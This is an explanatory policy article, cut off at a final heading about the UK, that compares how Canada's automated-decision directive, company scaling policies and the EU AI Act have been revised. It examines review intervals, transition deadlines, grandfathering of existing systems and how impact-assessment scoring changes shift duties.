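# How to revise binding AI rules: lessons from Canada's automated-decision directive, company scaling policies and the EU AI Act

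## What does it mean to change a rule that people must already follow?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) go out of date quickly, but people can plan only around rules that stay the same for a while. Canada's federal government faced this conflict early. Since April 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has set out what federal departments must do before they let a computer system make, or help make, a decision about someone's passport or employment insurance. To keep the directive up to date, the government at first required a review every six months. The officials who ran the reviews came to think this was too often. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (2022), Bitar, Hall and Deshaies argued that frequent change, among other problems, left departments and the public unsure what to expect. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive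 on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) set the interval at two years.

With the longer interval, a gap in the rules can now stand for two years before anyone has a duty to look for it. To limit that risk, the amended Directive lets the government's Chief Information Officer call a review outside the regular schedule when something urgent comes up.

Changing a rule in force is harder than writing a new one because people have already acted on the old version. A department may have bought a system and trained staff to run it, and a firm may have hired engineers to meet a deadline. A change can waste that work and make people doubt the next version, since a rule-maker who moved a deadline once may move it again.

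### Predictability and legitimacy

Predictability means that people can know their duties and plan around them. Bitar and colleagues treat it as a basic value of administrative rule-making and say that requirements should be stable enough for institutions and their clients to plan and act "with a reasonable degree of confidence". The stability needed depends on the plan, so a department running a three-month pilot needs less than one buying a system to use for ten years.

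A rule can be unpredictable even if it never changes. The Directive once covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, and Bitar and colleagues found that departments could not tell what counted as recommending. Some concluded that the rules did not cover systems with a smaller part in the process, such as one that reads text from a client's documents, though the drafters had meant to include them. Here an amendment could make duties clearer than leaving the text alone would.

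A rule change is legitimate when those who must follow the rule have reason to accept who changed it and how, even if they dislike the new content. Theories differ on whether that reason comes from legal authority, a say in the process or good results. The Directive looks weak on giving people a say. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, a legal analysis from the Université de Montréal, notes that the text requires no public consultation, although the officials in charge have chosen to survey stakeholders about proposed updates. Mabkhout also stresses publication. People who can read the rules that guide officials can better anticipate decisions and have less cause to suspect arbitrary ones, so publishing a change serves both predictability and legitimacy.

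Consultation slows revision. The amendments from the Directive's first review took more than 18 months to finalize, which Bitar and colleagues attribute to extensive consultation and the high level of approval required. By the time the new text came out, the government's use of AI had changed. A quicker process would have produced a more current rule, but departments would have had less warning and everyone else less chance to comment.

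Fast technical change makes this worse. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI models can gain new abilities abruptly as developers scale them up, so neither engineers nor officials can forecast well what the next model will do. One example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for several years. Earlier models had solved 2 percent of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 percent. Kolt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who waits for full information may act too late, and they recommend intervening early and then adapting continually.

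That advice creates difficulties for the people who must follow the rules. A rule made early rests on little evidence and will probably need correcting, and each hurried correction leaves less time to consult. Kolt and colleagues also note that the main AI governance frameworks provide for their own revision without specifying what information should prompt it. It is unclear, for example, what evidence would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its list of high-risk uses. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail in complex systems. This seems right for regulators, but a firm whose product falls just outside the list cannot tell what would lead the EU to add it.

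How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on how fast the uses it covers change, and those uses can lag well behind the newest models. Canadian departments adopted automated decision systems fairly slowly, according to Bitar and colleagues, and evidence about the Directive's gaps built up slowly too.

### Whom each instrument binds, and who can change it

An instrument is any document that sets rules. Three kinds have now been revised in AI: a government directive, company policies and a law. They are binding in quite different senses.

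Canada's Directive binds the government's own departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number at about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt from the Directive because of its founding statute. Private companies have no duties under the Directive, but it will affect those that want to sell systems to departments through their contracts.

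Enforcement is internal too. The Chief Information Officer's staff monitor compliance from within the Secretariat of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Possible consequences range from extra training to financial penalties for individual officials, but as of the 2022 review the Secretariat had disciplined no one under the Directive. Mabkhout notes that the Treasury Board also approves departments' funding and could withhold it, which would be a stronger sanction. She still doubts the Directive's force. It offers no concrete remedy to a person affected by a non-compliant decision, and departments had published only 32 of the required impact assessments by early 2026, when the government's register listed more than 400 AI systems. These figures suggest weak compliance but don't prove it, because many of those systems may not need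 an assessment.

The Treasury Board has authority over the Directive's text, and its Secretariat runs the reviews and drafts amendments. Changes to a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), can also alter what departments must do. Under the Directive, each system's AIA score determines its impact level, from I to IV, and higher levels bring heavier duties. The Chief Information Officer maintains the questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the level depends on weighted answers to 65 questions about risk, with a deduction for systems that score well on another 41 questions about safeguards. A new question or a different weight could therefore move a system to another level without any change to the Directive.

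A scaling policy sets out which safeguards an AI developer will apply as its models become more capable, and it binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". Anthropic enforces the policy itself. To help with this, it has a channel for staff to report suspected breaches and plans to have outside experts review its risk reports. It can also amend the policy on its own.

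Only part of the document consists of commitments, so a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has changed a rule must first check whether the passage was a rule. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone. It also publishes safety goals that it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

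A company can also change its conduct without changing its policy. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic updated the policy's web page two days later, but the page still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

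The EU AI Act is a law that binds providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems wherever they are based, if their activity falls within its scope. Matheson's *The AI Digital Omnibus* points out that these include banks, healthcare companies and public authorities as well as technology firms. National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission's AI Office. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* puts the top fine for breaking one of the Act's prohibitions at 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

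Amending the Act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission can change some parts alone, under powers the Act grants it. The Commission proposed the first amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council had both adopted it by 29 June 2026, although Kolt and colleagues had expected in 2025 that the Act itself would be difficult to amend. The process took a little over seven months. Canada took more than twice as long to make the first amendments to its internal directive, a type of instrument that administrations are supposed to be able to change quickly. How formal a rule is therefore seems a poor guide to how long it will stay the same, though the comparison is rough because the seven months leave out the work before the proposal.

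| Instrument | First version | Versions so far | Current version, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In effect 1 April 2019 | 4 (2019, 2021, 2023, 2025) | 2025 version |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as an example of a scaling policy | 19 September 2023 | 9 | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 (original and amended) | Text as amended by the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026 |

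These counts measure how often a text was reissued, not how much the duties changed. The AI Act has had only one amendment, but it postponed the duties for a whole class of systems by 16 months. The Canadian count leaves out changes to the questionnaire.

### The tools of revision

Rule-makers can change a rule, or prepare to change it, in several ways. These differ in whether the text changes, who has to agree and how much warning people get.

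- An amendment rewrites the text itself. In 2023 Canada extended its Directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring.
- A delegated act is an EU rule by which the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, under powers that the law grants and that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can add a use of AI to the AI Act's high-risk list this way. An implementing act is more limited: it sets uniform conditions for applying a law and leaves the law's text alone.
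- Guidance explains how the issuer reads the existing text. According to the Government of Canada, a chatbot that points clients to government websites is outside the Directive, while one that recommends a course of action to an officer is inside it.
- A review clause obliges someone to re-examine a rule by a date or after an event, and the rule stays in force meanwhile. The Directive's two-year review is one.
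- A sunset clause makes a rule or power expire on a set date unless someone renews it. The AI Act comes close to this with the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which lasts five years, but the power renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.
- A transition period is the time between a change taking effect and the date by which people must comply. Canada's 2023 amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, and departments had a further year to bring existing systems into line with the new measures.
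- Grandfathering exempts existing systems from a new rule, permanently or until someone changes them. Canadian departments need not apply the Directive to a system they developed or bought before April 2020 until they significantly modify it.

Guidance deserves more suspicion than its name suggests, because it can change what people must do without a vote or any change to the rule's text. A department that learns from guidance that its chatbot is covered by Canada's directive faces the same work as if the Treasury Board had amended the directive. Transition periods and grandfathering protect people who planned around the old rule, but they also make the people the new rule was meant to protect wait for it.

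Most revisions combine several tools. The Digital Omnibus is an amendment, and much of its effect is to give companies more time. Duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. It also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), advised businesses to treat the delay as extra time to comply, not as a loosening of their duties. When it wrote this in June 2026, the amendment had not yet become law and the August deadline still stood, so companies had to decide how much to spend on meeting a legally binding deadline that would very probably be postponed.

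## How has Canada revised its Directive on Automated Decision-Making?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the Directive four times since 2019 and issued a new version after three of them. The basic design has stayed the same. A named official is responsible for each system, and that official's duties increase with the system's impact level.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the responsible official, normally an assistant deputy minister, to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before a system goes into use. The same official must have the system tested for unintended bias, monitor its results and tell clients how they can challenge a decision. From impact level II upwards, the department must also tell clients that an automated system is involved and have at least one qualified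 expert review the system. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system.

### Three reviews instead of eight

With a review every six months from April 2019, the Secretariat would have held eight by April 2023. It held three.

The first review led to a revised text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), published on 29 March 2021. According to Bitar and colleagues, the Secretariat mostly clarified existing requirements, updated references to other policies and strengthened the transparency and quality assurance measures. The Secretary of the Treasury Board, the civil servant who heads the Secretariat, approved the changes. The amendments took more than 18 months to finalize, so officials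 must have started on them by about September 2019, close to when the first review was due. However, a timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dates the review to 2020–21. Either way, the second and third reviews were already past due when the first one produced a new text.

In the second review, in 2021–22, the Secretariat left the text alone and wrote guidelines on how to interpret it.

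The third review went much further. It began with a 2022 staff report by Bitar and colleagues, who made ten recommendations and noted that these were the policy team's position, not the government's. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat then consulted twice. Its *Troisième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décisions automatisée* (2022) summarizes the first round, which opened in April 2022, and a second Secretariat report with the same title covers the round that opened in September. After each round, officials published the main themes of the feedback and updated their recommendations.

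The amendments reached the Secretary for decision on 28 February 2023, according to the record of a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat briefing note, *Approval of proposed amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). They took effect eight weeks later. The government held two rounds of consultation and made much larger changes than in 2021, but it went from first consultation to new rules in about a year, evidently faster than when it first amended the Directive.

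### Why the interval grew to two years

Bitar and colleagues thought the six-monthly review had improved the directive's text and given people outside government a regular chance to comment. They still wanted reviews to be less frequent, for four reasons.

One was a lack of evidence, because gaps in a rule show up when departments try to apply it, and few had. Since April 2019, departments had published only five AIAs. Bitar and colleagues took this as a sign that departments were slow to automate decisions, but acknowledged that many institutions might not have heard of the Directive or understood what it covered. That second explanation is a reason against less frequent reviews, since if departments were running systems that needed an AIA without publishing one, the problem would go unnoticed for longer.

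They also argued that frequent change made the rules harder to plan around, but the text had changed only once in three years. If departments did find planning harder, it was presumably because another review was always due within months and might change the rules.

The slow pace of the first amendments was another argument for fewer reviews. If a review takes 18 months to produce a new text, its findings may be out of date by the time the text takes effect. But this is as much a reason to speed up approval as to hold fewer reviews, because a two-year interval doesn't shorten the process once it has begun.

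Their point about staff time is the most convincing. The team that ran the reviews also had to tell departments about the Directive and help them apply it. Because a review was always due, and sometimes two were underway at once, the team was likely to be in "review mode" at any point in the year and had less time to work with departments. A department that had never heard of the Directive would have benefited more from a call from the team than from another amendment.

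The longer review interval set in 2023 changed little in practice, because the government was already updating the directive about every two years. Versions appeared in April 2019, March 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, about 24, 25 and 26 months apart.

The directive provides for a review every two years "and as determined by the Chief Information Officer of Canada". This lets the Chief Information Officer order an off-cycle review, but the clause doesn't list events that should prompt one, set a deadline for finishing it or give anyone else the right to demand one. An urgent amendment would still need approval, and probably consultation, so the power can shorten the wait before a review starts but not the months that follow.

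The Secretariat's timeline shows no off-cycle review between the 2023 amendments and the start of the fourth regular review in summer 2024. The Secretariat used guidance to address generative AI, which was then new to most offices. According to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a presentation by the Secretariat's director for responsible data and AI, the Secretariat issued its guide for staff in autumn 2023 and updated it in winter 2024. The guide came much more quickly than the first amendments to the Directive had, but unlike the Directive, it is not binding.

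### What changed in 2023

The largest change extended the Directive to decisions about the government's own employees. It had previously covered only services to outside clients. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had criticized the Directive's scope since the government issued it, and news reports about automated hiring added to the pressure. Bitar and colleagues cite a recruitment campaign meant to diversify the senior ranks of the public service, in which automated systems shortlisted candidates using behavioural assessments and matched them to vacancies. They warned that the risk of bias could remain even if a person made the final choice, because people tend to trust a computer's output.

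The Government of Canada announced that the Directive now covers hiring, performance management and security screening. The Directive had left these uses out for four years despite a promised review every six months, which suggests that frequent reviews alone do not produce quick corrections.

Departments must now also publish the AIA and at least a plain-language summary of any expert review before launching a system. The old text required departments to publish an AIA but set no deadline, so they could wait until long after a system was in use. It required expert review of higher-impact systems but did not require anyone to publish the findings. If a department complies with the new rules, outsiders can object to a system before it affects anyone.

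Departments must also test the model for bias, where the old text required this only for the data, and they must keep a system's data traceable. They had always been required to give clients a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, but the Directive did not define the term. Bitar and colleagues proposed that an explanation should cover the system's role in the decision, the data behind it, how the system processes that data and what it produces. The 2023 text lists what an explanation must describe.

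The final wording sometimes differed from what the staff had recommended. Bitar and colleagues had suggested the word "support" to fix the confusion over systems that "recommend" a decision. The 2023 text instead covers any system used to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client", which includes a system that only scores an application, even if an officer makes the decision.

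Two additions were not among the ten staff recommendations. For systems above the lowest impact level, departments must now carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a measure affects different groups of people. The AIA also gained questions about effects on people with disabilities. Both additions may have come from the two rounds of consultation.

Under the revised directive, clients can challenge an automated decision but still cannot opt out of automation beforehand, a right that EU data protection law grants in some cases. Bitar and colleagues thought such a right might need legislation, which the Treasury Board cannot pass.

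### The fourth review and the 2025 text

In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat made its proposed wording easy to compare with the current text. Its slides showed additions in bold and deletions struck through, and its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set the two versions side by side. A survey was open until 8 January 2025, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. Macdonald dates the new text to June 2025, less than six months after the survey closed.

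The proposals dealt first with compliance. The 2023 text required departments to publish information on how well a system worked, but not to certify to the Secretariat that it met the rules. Officials proposed that before launching a system, a department should send the Secretariat a summary, approved by the responsible official, showing that the system was fair, effective and transparent and met the Directive's requirements. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly overview of these summaries.

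Officials also wanted to end the exclusion of Agents of Parliament, seven offices that include the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. They proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, inferring emotions, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

| Proposal, November 2024 | In force since 2025? |
|---|---|
| Departments must approve updates to an AIA, as well as make them | Yes |
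| The AIA asks who developed a system and how it performs for different groups | Yes |
| Departments send the Secretariat a compliance summary before launch | Very probably |
| The Directive covers Agents of Parliament | Probably |
| Departments monitor systems for effects on human rights | Probably |
| Departments no longer have to release their source code | Probably |
| Departments record complaints and staff overrides, and act on them | Possibly |
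| The Secretariat publishes a yearly overview of compliance | Unclear |
| The government lists unacceptable uses of AI | Proposed for other instruments; unclear |

Most of these answers are based on guidance that cites the new clauses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 instructions for the AIA refer to a duty to "review, approve and update" assessments, where the 2023 text required only review and updating. They also cite two reporting requirements, 6.5.1 and 6.5.2. The 2023 text had only 6.5.1, and officials had proposed the number 6.5.2 for the compliance summary.

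The evidence that the Agents of Parliament are no longer excluded is weaker. The 2023 text excluded all seven offices by name. The Government of Canada's June 2025 guide to the Directive's scope gives the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub as examples of excluded bodies and mentions none of the seven. Leaving them out would be odd if they were still excluded, but the list is not presented as complete.

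The evidence for a change on human rights comes from IAB Canada, a trade body for digital advertising. Its *Policy Summer Reading List*, written the week of the update, lists monitoring for "human rights implications" among the updated Directive's key elements. The 2023 text did not require this monitoring.

Canada has probably also removed the directive's duty to release source code. In 2023, clause 6.2.6 required departments to release the code of custom software that the government owned, with exceptions for secret material. The AIA instructions now cite that clause for a department's ability to access and test proprietary systems. Officials had argued that no other rule still required the government to release source code. If they did remove the duty, the public lost a means of checking these systems, even though the review was meant to reinforce transparency.

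The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* shows that the requirement for expert review has also moved, from 6.3.5 to 6.3.7. Two new clauses must therefore come before it. These could be the proposed duties to record complaints and act on them, but other additions could explain the new numbering equally well.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*, officials planned to put the list of unacceptable uses in the broader Policy and Directive on Service and Digital rather than in this Directive, so that it could also cover uses of AI that involve no administrative decision. The Secretariat amended both documents in August 2025. Its *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive* (2025) states that the overall aim was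 to stress that the requirements also apply to departments serving other departments. That aim is unrelated to banned uses, though the individual changes could still include a ban.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for far stronger safeguards, comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Neither the 2025 scope guide nor the new AIA instructions mention safety cases.

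### Has revision improved compliance?

The number of published AIAs is a poor measure of compliance. Departments had published five by the third review, fewer than two a year, but a higher rate since then would not by itself show that revising the directive had worked.

Bitar and colleagues had expected the number of AIAs to rise even without any amendment. The Directive exempts older systems, so it covers more systems as departments replace them. The pandemic had also drawn staff away from other work, and awareness of the rules was likely to spread. The 2023 amendments brought internal services into scope, which further increased the number of systems that need an AIA. A department can therefore publish more assessments than before while the number it has yet to publish also grows.

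Measuring compliance requires knowing how many systems should have an AIA. The federal AI Register, which the government released in November 2025, seems the obvious source for that number. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies. They sorted the entries by features such as primary users, development status and vendor, then coded the descriptions for information about the technology, the administrative process around it and the judgment that staff exercise.

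Das and colleagues found that departments had deployed 86 percent of the systems internally, for efficiency. The Register's entries describe technical capabilities well enough but leave out much of the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems depend on. They argue that the Register therefore presents AI as a reliable tool, when it should help people contest decisions. They warn that it could turn accountability into a compliance exercise for show.

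Das and colleagues studied how the government describes its systems. They did not audit the systems or check which ones comply with the Directive. Their coding also depends on interpretation. One researcher did the first round, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often coders agreed.

A system that only staff use can still affect the public and fall under the Directive, so the 86 percent figure does not show that most federal AI falls outside it. Under the scope guide, for example, the Directive covers a tool that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. But the Register also includes early projects, and the Directive applies only once a system is in use with real clients. The Register fields that Das and colleagues list do not show whether an entry falls under the Directive or has an AIA, so an outsider cannot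 tell how many AIAs are missing by comparing the published ones with the 409 systems.

The Secretariat evidently saw room for improvement, since the first goal of its fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The proposed summaries would give it information that the Register does not provide, and a published yearly overview would give outsiders some of the same information. The 2025 text has had little time to show an effect. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply.

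Enforcement seems not to have changed. As of 2022, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone, and no sanction against a department or an official has come to light since. A deeper weakness, according to Mabkhout, is that government directives of this kind lack truly binding legal status. Revision can clarify the duties and improve reporting, but the consequences for a department that ignores its duties still depend on whether one part of government is willing to penalize another.

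### Is a fifth review underway?

There is no public sign that a fifth review has begun. If the two-year interval runs from the June 2025 text, the review is due by June 2027. The fourth review started a little over a year after the 2023 amendments. At that pace, the fifth would have started in the second half of 2026.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *AI in the Public Service* (2026), a June 2026 note for the responsible minister, discusses the Register and the Directive but doesn't mention a review. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Service and Digital Announcements* page listed no review in March 2026 either. But that page also omits the 2025 amendments to the Directive, so officials could have started a review without announcing it there.

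## What happens to systems already in use when the rules change?

Each time the Treasury Board reissues the Directive, departments are running systems they built or bought under an earlier version. Companies in the EU will be in the same position when the AI Act's high-risk duties start. A rule-maker can apply the new rule to every system at once, give existing systems longer to comply, exempt them until someone modifies them, or exempt them permanently.

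### Who bears the cost

Applying a new rule to new and existing systems at once is the fastest way to protect the people whose cases they handle. It also treats competitors alike, since a company with an old hiring tool has the same duties as one with a new tool. But it burdens those who relied on the old rule. A department that cannot comply in time may have to switch its system off, leaving its clients to wait longer for decisions.

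This approach suits bans better than it suits duties to test and document. The AI Act's prohibitions cover a system no matter when it came onto the market. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Companies then had only a little over four months before the start of its ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

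A later deadline for existing systems lets their owners make the required changes during an upgrade they had already planned. Until the deadline, clients bear the risk from systems that may not meet the new rules. They know when the deadline is, although the rule-maker could move it.

If an existing system is exempt until someone modifies it, its owner largely decides when the exemption ends. Two people with identical applications can then have different rights because one department bought its software in 2019 and another in 2021. Companies that enter the market later are also at a disadvantage, because they pay for compliance and their older competitors do not. A permanent exemption has the same effects indefinitely. Neither Canada nor the EU openly exempts old systems permanently, but a system that nobody significantly modifies can stay exempt for as long as it runs.

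### Canada's deadlines and its modification test

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's side-by-side text sets out the deadlines for the amendments of 25 April 2023. Existing systems had until 25 April 2024 to meet five requirements covering explanations of decisions, bias testing, data governance, expert review and Gender-based Analysis Plus. Systems that departments developed or bought after 25 April 2023 had only until 25 October 2023 to comply. The shorter deadline makes sense because designing a safeguard into a new system is usually cheaper than adding it to an old one.

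The extra year did not apply to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The Directive required an AIA before launch, so a hiring tool that had been running since 2021 but came into scope only in 2023 had missed the deadline before the requirement applied to it.

The draft of the 2025 version, which officials published in November 2024, deleted both of the 2023 deadlines without replacing them. The final version evidently included the 24 June 2026 deadline that The Button Newsletter reports. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, a compliance framework from a Canadian consultancy, gives the same date and applies it to systems from before 24 June 2025. Both are secondary sources with services to sell, but the date is very probably right, because the government dated its guide to the Directive's scope 24 June 2025 and existing systems got one year in 2023. Neither source mentions extra time for newer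 systems.

Systems from before April 2020 have no deadline, because they stay exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The Government of Canada's scope guide gives examples of changes that do and do not count as significant.

| Brings an old system into scope | Leaves it exempt |
|---|---|
| Upgrading its analytical capabilities or functioning | Regular maintenance and security patches |
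| Changing which clients it affects | Retraining the model without a significant effect on its capabilities or functioning |
| Using it for a related or different service | Moving it unchanged to another host, such as the cloud |
| Giving it to another department for that department's service | |

The test covers changes of use as well as changes to software. A department that starts applying an unchanged system to a new group of clients has to treat it as a new system. This is sensible because a tool that works well for one group may work badly for another.

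Retraining is harder to classify. Under the guide's general rule, a change to scope or functionality counts if it "could impact the decision". Retraining a model on newer data can change who gets refused, even if the model's capabilities stay the same. But the guide's example would let a department treat that retraining as routine, and a department that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to read the example broadly.

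### How a new questionnaire can raise a system's impact level

A system's duties can also change when the government rewrites the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), because they depend on the impact level the AIA assigns. Each answer about risk adds points to a raw impact score, and each answer about safeguards adds points to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80 percent of its maximum, the raw score falls by 15 percent. The result, as a share of the maximum risk score, sets the impact level, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent.

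The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat kept this method in 2025 but changed the questions and their weights. The earlier version had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. The 2025 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75, a maximum that had risen to 77 by May 2026. The extra risk points are spread unevenly.

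| Risk area | Earlier maximum (share of total) | 2025 maximum (share of total) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 (21%) | 22 (13%) |
| System | 0 (0%) | 17 (10%) |
| Algorithm | 6 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Decision | 7 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Impact | 42 (33%) | 52 (31%) |
| Data | 44 (35%) | 55 (33%) |

Questions about the system and its algorithm now account for 19 percent of the risk points, up from 5 percent. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), these questions cover, for example, who developed the system, whether it keeps learning while in use, whether it considers protected characteristics such as race, and whether staff could carry on without it. A self-learning system from an outside vendor will therefore probably score relatively higher than before, and a simple rule-based system relatively lower.

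Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials in charge and reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The Secretariat has adjusted the scoring as it added new questions.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a department assesses the same system under both versions, and the system gets the same share of the risk points each time.

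| | Earlier version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 70 of 126 (56%) | 94 of 169 (56%) |
| Mitigation score | 38 of 46 (83%) | 55 of 75 (73%) |
| Reduction | 15% | None |
| Final score | 59.5 of 126 (47%) | 94 of 169 (56%) |
| Impact level | II | III |

The system is no riskier by the questionnaire's own measure. It moves up a level because its safeguards, which used to clear the 80 percent threshold, now fall short of it. Five more mitigation points would have brought it to 60 of 75, cut its risk score to 47 percent and kept it at Level II. (With a maximum of 77 it would need seven.)

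The reduction can change a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. For the boundary between Levels II and III, the range is from just over 50 percent to about 59 percent, because reducing a score of 59 percent by 15 percent of its value gives about 50 percent. Systems elsewhere on the scale can gain or lose the reduction without any change in their duties.

Real systems can score close to the boundary between impact levels. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing recalculations of benefit claims. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, received no reduction and was placed at Level I. If the department used the 126-point version of the assessment, 30 points is 24 percent of the maximum, and three more points would have put the system at Level II.

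### What Level III adds

The most expensive new duty for the invented system would be having a human make every final decision. At Level II, a system can decide cases without direct human involvement. The November 2024 draft kept this rule from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text. The Button Newsletter, which describes the rules now in force, also lists human intervention as mandatory at Level III and above. If the invented system had been approving applications on its own, the department would have to assign officers to make the final decisions and would lose much of the time it had saved.

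Under both the 2023 text and the draft, approval would also move up to the deputy head. The Button Newsletter states that deputy ministers must authorize Level II systems as well. If that is true of the final 2025 text, the department would already have needed the deputy head's approval at Level II.

The draft added two smaller duties at Level III. Staff would need recurring training that covers the technical side of the system, and the notice to clients would have to direct them to a published explanation of how the system works. These duties may have changed before the Treasury Board adopted the final version. Expert review already applies at Level II, so it would not be new.

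None of these duties would apply on the day the questionnaire changed, because a system's impact level changes only when the department completes a new AIA. Departments must review their assessments whenever a system's functionality or scope changes, and also on a schedule they set themselves. The government advises more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients or have a high impact level. The hypothetical system would stay at Level II until its next review. In effect, each department sets the length of the transition period for its own existing systems.

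Departments also score their own systems and are instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. So a department that knows little about a product can give it a lower risk score than one that has investigated the same product thoroughly. The 2025 questions partly address this. For example, a department can now answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data is biased or representative, and must explain why.

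### The EU exempts some systems and sets deadlines for others

Article 111 of the AI Act covers systems that were on the market before the duties applied. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have until 2 August 2027 to comply if they were released before 2 August 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Digital Omnibus did not change this deadline. Developers replace their leading models so quickly that many of the older ones will probably be out of use by then.

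The Omnibus added a much shorter transition period for systems that generate text, images, audio or video. According to Latham & Watkins' *AI Act Update*, which describes the political agreement of May 2026, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had four months, until 2 December, to start marking their output as AI-generated in a way that machines can detect. Systems released on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. The Omnibus entered into force only six days before that cut-off, so companies that wanted to plan around the date had to rely on the political agreement.

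High-risk systems get the most generous treatment. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. For systems meant for public authorities, however, the Act as passed in 2024 requires providers and deployers to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes the system. Someone denied a benefit by an old system will therefore get the Act's protection eventually, but a job applicant rejected by an equally old system at a private company may not.

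The original cut-off for this exemption was 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the cut-off to the duties' new start dates. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* lists these as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. On that basis, the postponement gave companies more time and also widened the exemption. A standalone system released in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties for as long as its design stays the same.

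The EU is also less clear than Canada about which changes end the exemption. The Act's preamble equates "significant change" with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. High-risk systems must pass this assessment before sale, but an exempt system may never have had one, leaving no assessment to check the change against. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The law firm Arendt's *AI Act* page, with updates to June 2026, lists guidelines on the Act's prohibitions and a code of practice on transparency, but no guidelines on substantial modification. A company deciding whether to improve an old system can't yet know which improvements would end its exemption.

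### The UK loosened its rule for existing systems too

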